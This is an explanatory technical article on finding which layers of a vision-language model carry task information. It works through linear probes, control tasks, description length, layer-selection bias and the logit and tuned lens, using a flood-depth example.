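# Finding which layers of a vision-language model carry task information: linear probes, the logit lens, CKA and attention entropy

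## What does it mean for a layer of a vision-language model to carry task information?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and describe scenes. A VLM has dozens of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Researchers want to know at which layers the information needed for a given task appears, partly because knowing this would let them train only the layers that matter, or take a prediction from a middle layer and skip the rest. Test scores do not help much in finding these layers. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* that benchmark accuracy can miss information in a model's internal representations.

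This research usually produces a layer map, a profile with one measurement per layer, which researchers use to say where in the model something happens. But for a VLM that estimates the depth of floodwater, a statement like "layer 23 carries depth" can mean at least four different things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a layer holds.

### One photograph and one question

Suppose a user gives a VLM a photograph of a car in a flooded street and asks "How deep is the water?"

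The photograph goes to the vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and refines these vectors through its own stack of layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, count 576 vectors for one 336-pixel view, in a 24 by 24 grid.

The connector then maps each patch vector into the language model's vector space. It is usually a single linear layer, a small multilayer network or an attention-based module (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, *LATENTLENS*, 2026). Some connectors also combine vectors. For example, the one in Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The connector outputs visual tokens, each holding the features of one region of the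 photograph.

The third part, the language decoder, does most of the computation. It splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. "How deep is the water?" makes about six tokens, leaving aside the chat formatting. In the simplest design, these join the 576 visual tokens in one sequence of 582 positions, which passes through the decoder's layers. *ViCA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation VLMs need, lists 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open VLM.

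A hidden state is the vector that a layer holds for one token position. This model has 582 hidden states after each layer, about 2.4 million numbers in all, and "the information at layer 23" could refer to any one of them, all of them together or their average. Researchers collect hidden states with a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs and saves its output. VLM-Lens, a toolkit built by Sheta and colleagues, does this for 16 families of VLMs.

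Each layer first uses attention to move information between positions, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. In attention, the layer computes a query vector for each position, and a key and a value vector for every position it may read from. How well the query matches each key determines the attention weights, softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values.

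Both steps add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. Each position therefore has one running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds a term. The hidden state after layer 23 is the original token vector plus everything added by the layers up to and including layer 23, so finding water depth in that state does not show that layer 23 added it.

In most decoders, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the photograph comes before the question, the visual tokens cannot contain any information about the question, at any layer. The last position can attend to the whole input, and the model predicts the next word from it. After the final layer, the model normalises the last position's hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary. If "30" gets the highest score, the answer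 begins with "30".

### Two ways of letting the image in

LLaVA and the Qwen-VL models place visual tokens in the text sequence, as described above. Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in September 2024, keeps image features outside the sequence, and its decoder reads them through added cross-attention layers. *Mllama*, Hugging Face's documentation for the model, explains that the text contains only a placeholder where the image belongs.

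In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from the text positions, and the keys and values come from the image features. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same arrangement and softmax formula in a different model. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision has 40 decoder layers. In 32 of them, text positions attend only to other text positions. The other eight are cross-attention layers, which a copy of the model's configuration on Hugging Face lists as layers 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting from 0. Layer 23 is therefore the 24th layer and the fifth in which text positions can attend to image features.

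The image features include more than the output of the encoder's last layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, notes that encoders trained to match images with captions fail to preserve fine-grained information about location. Meta therefore joins the outputs of five intermediate encoder layers to the final one, giving 7,680 numbers per patch. This detail presumably matters for a waterline on a car door. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), a 560-pixel image gives 40 by 40 patches, so the text positions can attend to 1,600 patches.

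The choice of design decides what a researcher can measure:

- In LLaVA every visual token has a hidden state at every decoder layer, and one can follow a patch of floodwater through all 32 of them. Llama 3.2 Vision offers nothing comparable. Its image features leave the encoder once and stay as they are, and only the text positions change from layer to layer.
- Attention weights mean different things. In LLaVA one softmax covers image and text together, so the share that goes to the image can rise or fall. In a cross-attention layer the weights over the image always sum to one, even if the question has nothing to do with the picture.
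- Cross-attention layers have a volume control. The code in vLLM, a library for running language models, multiplies what the layer adds by a learned gate between −1 and 1. If the gate is near zero, the layer may focus sharply on the waterline and still contribute almost nothing.

Meta dropped the separate design in its next generation, Llama 4, from April 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation, these models use early fusion, which means they process image and text input together from the start. Findings about the cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2 Vision have no direct counterpart in early-fusion models.

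### Four claims in one sentence

With this in place, "layer 23 carries water depth" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | Measurement that addresses it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A simple reader can recover water depth from the layer | Linear probe: a linear model trained on the layer's frozen hidden states | The probe predicts depth on photographs outside its training set |
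| The layer already favours depth words | Logit lens: the model's own final norm and output matrix, applied early | Words such as "30" or "deep" rank high at layer 23 |
| Fine-tuning changed the layer | Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 | The score between the original and the tuned model is low on the same photographs |
| The model's answer depends on the layer | An intervention such as activation patching, which swaps in a hidden state from another run | The stated depth changes after the swap |

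Any one of these can hold while another fails. A probe has its own trained weights, so it may recover water depth from a direction that no later layer uses. Researchers call a property decodable when a stated kind of probe can recover it, whether or not the model uses it. The logit lens trains no weights, so it is less flexible and can miss the depth if layer 23 holds it in a form that only later layers turn into words. It can also give a false positive, since "deep" may rank high simply because the question contains it.

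Fine-tuning may change a layer for reasons unrelated to water, for instance because the model has learned to reply with only a number. The model's answer may also depend on a layer from which no linear probe can recover the water's depth. Perhaps that layer only locates the car's wheels, and later layers work out how much of them is under water.

Attention entropy is not in the table because it does not directly test any of the four claims. It measures how widely the attention weights are spread over the image, and is low when a few patches receive most of the weight. It describes where text positions attend but does not measure what information they get from the image.

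Papers do not always distinguish these claims. In its abstract, *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Fuad, Qian and Zhu, 2026), the source of the flood example, describes layer 23 as where depth first becomes linearly decodable. The same abstract calls the layers chosen for training "causally relevant". A probe can support the claim about decodability, but causal relevance concerns the model's answers, so establishing it requires an intervention.

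Testing the claim about fine-tuning requires two models to compare, and the most common way to produce the second with modest computing resources is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, called an adapter, so that the layer uses W + BA. The dimension that B and A share, called the rank, is small. Fuad and colleagues use a rank of 16, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, 1/128 of the 16.8 million in W. (Their variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision to save memory.) Since W never changes, a researcher can switch the adapters off to recover the original model exactly, then run the same photographs through both versions and compare them layer by layer. However, an adapter in layer 5 alters the input of every later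 layer, so the hidden states of layer 20 can differ between the two models even if layer 20 has no adapter.

### Later layers do not add information about the photograph

A model like LLaVA cannot literally gain new information about the water depth between layers 10 and 23, even if a probe for the depth fails at layer 10 and succeeds at layer 23.

Write H₂₂ for all the hidden states after layer 22, at all 582 positions together, and H₂₃ for those after layer 23. Let Y be the true water depth. The model computes H₂₃ from H₂₂ and from nothing else. Information theory has a theorem for this situation, the data processing inequality, which says that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Mutual information, written I, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from knowing another. So

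I(H₂₃; Y) ≤ I(H₂₂; Y),

and the same holds at every step back to the pixels. Taken as a whole, a later layer has at most as much information about the water as an earlier one, and the photograph has at least as much as any of them.

Information can still become easier to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could learn as much from the ciphertext as from the plain text. Any real reader learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it, even though decryption adds no information in the theorem's sense.

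Their remedy is to measure information relative to a fixed family of predictors. The usable information in X about Y is the drop in prediction error between the best predictor in the family that cannot see X and the best one that can. Prediction error here is the expected negative log-probability that a predictor gives to the true value of Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. If the predictors are linear, with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it reduces to the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression on X explains. Researchers commonly report R² for linear probes on numerical targets. A rise in R² from layer 10 to layer 23 therefore means that the layers in between have made water depth more available to a linear predictor, but depth information may already have been present at layer 10.

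Information can also move between positions. The inequality limits the information in all positions together, but the information at a single position can still grow. At the input, the position of the question mark holds the same vector for every photograph, so it carries no information about the water. By a late layer, attention may have brought in enough information from other positions to identify the depth. Sheta and colleagues average over positions before they train their probes. This does not remove the problem, because the average discards most of what the individual vectors contain, and how much information about the water depth survives may differ from layer to layer.

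Llama 3.2 Vision has eight cross-attention layers that break this chain. Layer 23, for example, computes H₂₃ from both H₂₂ and the image features, so the text positions can together contain more information about the water after this layer than before it. They can contain at most what H₂₂ and the image features contain jointly. Layers 0 to 2 come before any cross-attention. Until the model starts to write its answer, their hidden states are identical for every photograph paired with the same question, so no probe can find water depth there. If a probe suddenly succeeds from layer 3 onwards, the layers may have converted information that the text positions already held, or a cross-attention layer may have added new information from the image. The probe score alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

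The chain can also be broken in models that place visual tokens in the sequence. Qwen3-VL does this, but it also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers. Du and colleagues point out that hidden states from these early layers mix the added features with the results of earlier computation. For Qwen3-VL, the inequality therefore applies only after the last addition, and a rise in a probe's score before that point may come from newly added image features.

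## What does a linear probe show about a layer?

To map water depth through a VLM with linear probes, a researcher would:

1. Collect flood photographs with known water depths and split them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Freeze the VLM, run every photograph through it with the same question, and save the hidden state at one chosen position after each layer.
3. Fit a separate linear model for each layer on the training photographs, using the validation photographs to choose settings.
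4. Score each of these probes on the test photographs and plot the scores by layer.

If the property is a category, such as whether the water reaches the car's doors, the probe is usually a logistic regression. Let hᵢ be the hidden state for photograph i, yᵢ its label and n the number of training photographs. The probe computes a probability for every category, softmax(Whᵢ + b), and fitting it means finding the W and b that minimise

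−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖².

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The term λ‖W‖², called regularisation, penalises large weights. If the property is a number, such as depth in centimetres, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

Researchers usually score a ridge probe by R², which compares its squared errors on the test photographs with those from guessing the average depth every time:

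R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)².

Here ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean depth in the test set. If the depths have a standard deviation of 30 cm, a probe with a root-mean-square error of 15 cm has an R² of 0.75. With an error of 36 cm, R² is −0.44, which means the probe is less accurate than guessing the mean every time. Negative values usually come from overfitting or from test photographs that differ from the training ones, such as photographs of deeper floods, so they do not show that the layer lacks depth information.

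Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and called these classifiers probes. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, the probes' validation error fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. They also built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that its first half did nothing useful.

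Researchers were doing related work on language at the same time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces probing to studies of word vectors from 2015, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2016 to 2019 as the years when it flourished. Most of the evidence on how probes go wrong therefore comes from text models, though the problems also apply to VLMs.

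### Choices that change the score

The first choice is which token position to probe. A probe on the last token tests whether depth information has reached the position from which the model predicts its answer, while a probe on the visual tokens tests whether that information is available at the image positions. The two probes can give quite different results for which layers of the same model carry depth information.

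An image produces hundreds of visual tokens, so researchers usually average their vectors, which limits what a probe can find. A linear function of an average equals the average of that function over the individual tokens. If one patch out of 576 shows the waterline, it has a weight of 1/576 in the result, and the probe cannot use the patch's location unless the vectors encode it.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, ran into this problem with six small VLMs. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way a bicycle is heading. For spatial properties, they added a second set of probes, which average the left and right parts of the image separately and join the results. Sometimes, mostly at short distances,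 this recovered spatial information from the vision encoder that the plain average had lost. The probes also got worse quickly as the object moved further from the camera. Dilution may explain part of this, since a distant pedestrian covers fewer patches.

In the language decoder, Theodoridis and colleagues join the averaged visual tokens to the hidden state of the last token and fit one probe to both. This is a reasonable test of whether a layer has the information in either the visual tokens or the last token. But a high score does not show which one supplied it, so tracing information from the image to the answer would require separate probes.

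A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, unless the points are arranged in a special way. Only held-out accuracy is informative, because a probe could fit 1,000 training photographs perfectly even if their labels were random. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, warns that high probe accuracy is often too easy to reach when hidden states have many dimensions and the classification task is simple. Alain and Bengio reduced the dimensions by pooling or by keeping a fixed random subset of features. In one network they kept 1,000 features per layer, although one layer had 426,320.

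Regularisation can also favour some layers over others. If layer 30 has larger hidden states than layer 5, its probe can make the same predictions with smaller weights and so incurs a smaller penalty for the same λ. Theodoridis and colleagues found that variances differed substantially between layers, so they rescaled every dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using training-set statistics. Rescaling can change whether the fitting procedure finds a linear boundary, but not whether one exists. Choosing λ separately for each layer on validation data also helps correct for differences in scale.

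Finally, a probe may be able to predict the label from the question alone. Suppose a dataset pairs some photographs with "How deep is the water around the truck?" and others with "How deep is the water around the bicycle?" Trucks can drive into deeper water, so a probe could predict depth fairly well from the word "truck". In the experiment by Sheta and colleagues, one question asks how many things are brown blocks or green metallic cylinders to the right of a tiny cylinder. Questions that join two groups with "or" probably have larger answers than questions about one group. The probe could use this difference because the average over all input positions includes the question. Running the same questions with a blank image would show how much of the score comes from the text. Theodoridis and colleagues avoid the problem by asking one fixed question for each property.

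### Is it the layer or the probe?

A high test score can still depend more on the probe than on the layer. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduced control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. The paper trained probes to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all) from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, every distinct word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might count as a verb throughout. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word from its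 hidden state and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags.

| Probe (Hewitt and Liang) | ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

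On layer 1, the large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags, so almost all of its extra capacity goes into memorising words. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on real tags and makes it much more selective. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also improve selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably do so.

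The two linear rows matter most for layer maps. Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. If so, the accuracy gap would be weak evidence of where the model represents parts of speech.

An untrained network is another useful comparison. When Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on layer 2. Alain and Bengio similarly found that untrained layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. The equivalent test for a VLM would be to randomise the decoder's weights and repeat the whole layer map.

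Control tasks are harder to build for photographs than for single words, because a photograph usually doesn't appear in both the training and test sets, as a word does. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

Sheta and colleagues instead use a nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units and compare its accuracy on true labels with its accuracy on randomly shuffled ones. This control is weaker than it looks, because memorising shuffled training labels does not help on new examples, so even a very powerful probe should score around chance on the test set. Beating this control shows that the hidden states predict the label, but not how much the probe's own capacity contributed or whether the question's wording helped.

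A closer equivalent gives the same random label to examples that share something a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for token positions in text models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so one control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, to test whether a probe can distinguish successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

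With flood photographs, a researcher could assign one random depth to all pictures of the same street. If a probe predicts these depths for new pictures of the same streets, it can recognise streets, and some of its score on the real depths may come from memorising each street's water depth. Keeping each street entirely in either the training or the test set is simpler. Theodoridis and colleagues do this with simulated towns.

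For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times and reports 1 − (probe error / average control error), where the control error is the error on shuffled targets. A score of 0 means that the probe does no better on the real targets than on the shuffled ones. This score can make a probe look better than R² does. For example, a badly overfitted probe might have a mean squared error of 1.2 times the target variance on the real targets and 1.8 times on the shuffled ones. It would score 0.33, but its R² would be −0.2, which is worse than guessing the mean.

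*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation contains nothing useful for predicting random labels, so control accuracy must come entirely from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The objection seems partly right. A probe can recall a word's random tag only if the layer lets it identify the word, so control accuracy partly measures the layer too. Selectivity is therefore better used as a warning about memorisation than as a corrected accuracy score.

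### Should the probe be simple?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against restricting the probe when the aim is to estimate how much information a layer contains. A weak probe underestimates the mutual information between the hidden states and the property, so researchers should use the best-performing probe, however complex. On this view, a probe that finds linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task. The paper accepts that, as a consequence, a language model's hidden states contain as much information about the property as the original sentence does.

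Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task is valid in information theory. They also compared control tasks with the rival paper's method, control functions, which measures how much information is lost when a chosen function is applied to the hidden states. They found the two methods nearly equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

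Layer maps give a further reason to use simple probes. Later layers of a model like LLaVA add no information about the photograph, so the accuracy of a perfect probe reading all positions would stay flat or fall with depth for every property. Accuracy can rise in a layer map only because the probe is limited. The probe's limits therefore help define what the map shows, and linear probes have the advantage that their limits are well known.

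Linear probes also have practical advantages. Fitting one is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima, which Alain and Bengio gave as a reason not to move to multi-layer probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more data, which matters when the dataset is a few hundred labelled photographs. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that after the final normalisation, the model applies only a linear map to the hidden state. A linear probe at that point therefore comes close to showing what the model can use, but only at the last position, where the answer comes from.

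Belinkov quotes another argument from earlier work, that complex probes may pick up features the network does not use. Linear probes can do that too, so this is a reason for caution with all probes. Belinkov also reports a compromise from researchers on the other side of the debate, who suggest plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes to show the whole trade-off.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

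Two layers may allow the same final accuracy even though one needs far more training data or a much larger probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that counts this effort in bits.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states of 1,000 flood photographs, and only the sender has the labels, "shallow" or "deep". Sending them without any probe costs one bit per label, 1,000 bits in all. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a small first block at this price. Both sides then fit the same probe to that block and use its probabilities to encode the next block more cheaply. They refit on everything sent so far and repeat. With K categories and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total cost is

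L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ examples. If the probe becomes reliable after 50 photographs, most labels are cheap to send. If it needs 500, the total is much higher, even if both probes end up equally accurate. A second version, variational coding, charges directly for the information in the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results.

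Measuring description length corrects a case in which accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's input layer, a large nonlinear probe scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags and only 93.7% on the real ones. The online code, which measures description length, took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the real tags were easier to learn. Description length was also more stable between runs. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the codelengths stayed well separated, at around 96 and 115 kilobits.

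Layer 1 is better by these codelengths, whereas layer 2 is better by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, even though both methods are meant to correct accuracy and were applied to the same model and property. Which layer best represents parts of speech therefore depends on how "best" is defined. I expect the same is true of water depth.

Online coding also has to be adjusted for small datasets. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which is about 950 words in their dataset but only one photograph in a dataset of 1,000.

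### Picking the best layer by chance

Even with a suitable probe, reporting only the best layer's accuracy biases the result upward. Suppose a decoder has 32 layers, none of which contains anything about the property, and a researcher tests each layer's probe on 100 photographs, half of them labelled "deep". Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points. If the 32 accuracies are independent and approximately normal, the highest will on average be about 2.07 standard errors above 50%, or about 60%.

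This score would be more convincing if only one probe had been tested. A probe that guesses gets 60 or more out of 100 right only about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 32 such probes does so is about 60%.

In a real model the scores are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and all the probes are tested on the same photographs. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the best score would average about 57%, so the bias would be smaller but still present. To remove it, the researcher can choose the layer on the validation photographs and then score that layer once on the test set. In this example the test score would average 50%, the correct value.

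The same problem affects claims about the first layer where a property is decodable, such as Fuad and colleagues' claim about layer 23. If the rule is "the first layer to score 60% or more" and ten uninformative layers come before the first informative one, there is roughly a 25% chance that at least one of the ten reaches 60%. This again assumes independence and 100 test photographs.

Chance can also change the ranking of informative layers. Suppose a probe on layer 23 classifies 84 test photographs correctly and a probe on layer 20 classifies 80. Eight photographs are classified correctly only by the layer 23 probe, and four only by the layer 20 probe. Twelve flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 39% of the time, so the data do not show that layer 23 is better.

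Repeating the training does not fix this. Theodoridis and colleagues train each probe ten times and report that accuracy varies by about 2 percentage points between runs. But for two-way questions, all ten runs use the same 100 test images, so this variation doesn't include the error from having so few images. Their main contrasts, between probes at chance and probes close to perfect, are far too large for that error to matter, but a claim about two adjacent layers would need more images.

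### Perfect scores and failed probes

When a probe scores close to 100% at every layer, its accuracy cannot show how the layers differ. On Meta's Chameleon, for example, one probe reached 100% in all 32 layers. This shows that the probed property is linearly decodable throughout, provided the question and the dataset do not give it away. Sheta and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on several properties for two of their models, so accuracy could hardly separate the middle layer from the last. Alain and Bengio's curve for ResNet-50 was informative because distinguishing 1,000 categories left plenty of room for error. A researcher whose probe scores near 100% everywhere can have it predict depth in centimetres instead of "shallow" or "deep", train it on fewer examples, or measure description length instead of accuracy.

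Low scores are just as easy to misread, because a probe can fail even when the layer represents the property. The researcher may have probed the wrong position, averaged away the relevant patches, used too few examples or set λ too high. Belinkov quotes early papers that took a failed probe as a sign that the layer did not represent the property.

A layer may also encode the property in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose a layer holds the height of a car's wheel and the fraction of the wheel that is under water as two separate linear features. Water depth is their product, which a linear probe can only approximate but a later layer could compute. Hewitt and Liang found a real case when they probed ELMo for which word each word in a sentence depends on. A simple probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a nonlinear one 92.3%. The nonlinear probe was barely selective, but nonlinear probes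 remained the most accurate in some settings even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity. They concluded that the simple probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

When Theodoridis and colleagues write that a model does not encode a property at some layer, they state that they mean "not linearly". In a layer map of water depth, a low score at layer 10 should likewise be taken to mean only that this probe, at this position and with this much data, could not predict the depth.

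## What does the logit lens show about a layer?

A linear probe needs labelled photographs for training, and part of its score may come from that training. The logit lens avoids both problems by using weights that the model already has. It takes the hidden state of an earlier layer ℓ and applies the two steps that normally follow the last layer, the final normalisation and the output matrix W, which has one row for each vocabulary entry:

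zℓ = W · Norm(hℓ).

The resulting scores are called logits. Sorting them shows which words the hidden state favours, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

The final hidden state equals hℓ plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. Applied at layer 23, it gives the output the model would produce if the later layers added nothing.

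The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using the text model GPT-2. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave plausible guesses, and the last layers refined these. For the word beginning "aut" in a sentence about GPT-3, the top guess at an earlier layer was the ending "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive".

The post gives two reasons why this works. The residual stream tends to keep features in the same directions from layer to layer, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to spread a computation over many small steps. A model could work equally well without either tendency.

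### A margin for each layer

The top-ranked word is a coarse measure, because it doesn't show how close the other words came. A finer score is the margin between the correct answer token a and its best rival:

mℓ = zℓ(a) − max zℓ(v), with the maximum over all v ≠ a.

The margin is positive exactly when the correct answer ranks first. Suppose the water is 30 cm deep and "30" is a single token. If "30" scores 11.2 at layer 20 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, "20", scores 12.0, the margin is −0.8. If their scores at layer 23 are 14.1 and 12.6, the margin is 1.5, and "30" is about 4.5 times as probable as "20" (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5).

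The layer at which the margin turns positive can depend on which rival tokens are included. If the rivals include the whole vocabulary, the highest-scoring one in an early layer may be a comma, so the margin partly measures whether the model is about to produce a number. If they include only the other depths, the margin measures which depth scores highest at that layer.

A researcher also has to choose between the correct answer and the answer that the model finally gives. If the model often gets the depth wrong, the average margin for the correct answer can stay negative through the last layer, even though the model settled on its own answer much earlier. (The results of margin measurements in LLaVA, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL come later, with attention entropy.)

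### A linear probe with fixed weights

For two answer words a and b, with rows w_a and w_b in the output matrix, the difference in logits is

zℓ(a) − zℓ(b) = (w_a − w_b) · Norm(hℓ).

The logits are a linear function of the normalised hidden state, like the output of a linear probe, so Krojer and colleagues describe the logit lens as an unsupervised version of linear probing.

If the sign of this difference separates deep from shallow floods at layer 23, a linear probe on the normalised state there can separate them too, using w_deep − w_shallow as its weights. The best linear classifier is therefore at least as accurate as the lens on any set of photographs. The lens cannot memorise labels, so it needs no control task, but choosing the best of 32 layers still biases the result upward.

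All this requires the difference between the scores for "deep" and "shallow" to change with the photograph. If "deep" scores higher than "shallow" for every photograph, the lens has decoded nothing about the water.

A failed reading shows much less. The lens compares any two words along a single direction, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions it can miss a label stored in any of the others. For example, suppose a model has two dimensions and two words, and its output matrix has the row (1, 0) for "deep" and (−1, 0) for "shallow". The matrix ignores the second coordinate. Layer 1 stores the depth of the flood in that coordinate, and layer 2 adds the second coordinate to the first. Normalisation divides each state by its root mean square.

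| | Deep flood | Shallow flood |
|---|---|---|
| State after layer 1 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Logit of "deep" minus logit of "shallow" | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| State after layer 2 | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Logit of "deep" minus logit of "shallow" | 2.35 | −1.26 |

After layer 1, the lens scores "deep" higher for both photographs, by the same amount, yet a linear probe that reads the second coordinate would classify both correctly. The lens succeeds only after layer 2, which moves the existing information about the flood to where the output matrix can read it, without adding any. A layer map would therefore put depth at layer 2 if made with the logit lens and at layer 1 if made with probes.

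The post by nostalgebraist makes this point more generally. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still perform the same computation. All the information would survive, but the output matrix could no longer turn the intermediate states into sensible words.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues show an example in which it gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other text models, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

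The lens also favours certain words regardless of the input. Belrose and colleagues found that for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities diverge from those of the final layer by around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a trained affine map between the hidden state and the logit lens:

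TunedLensℓ(hℓ) = LogitLens(Aℓhℓ + bℓ).

Each layer has its own matrix Aℓ and vector bℓ, together called a translator. The model and its output matrix stay frozen. The translator is trained on ordinary text to minimize the KL divergence between its word probabilities and those of the final layer. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, each layer's translator has about 16.8 million trainable numbers, compared with none for the logit lens.

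The vector bℓ corrects for the average of what later layers add, which the logit lens ignores and which may be far from zero. The matrix Aℓ corrects for features whose directions change between layers, and for a few dimensions with very large values that appear only in some layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. On Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, a lens trained on LLaMA worked almost as well as one trained on Vicuna. A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version could therefore probably use the same translators for both.

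However, because the tuned lens is trained, a successful reading shows less than one made with the output matrix alone. In the two-dimensional example, a translator for layer 1 could add the second coordinate to the first, as layer 2 does. The tuned lens would then give the right word at layer 1, even though the output matrix alone gives no sign of it there. This shows only that an affine map can predict the model's final answer from layer 1. A linear probe shows nearly the same thing, but it is trained on correct labels instead of the model's outputs.

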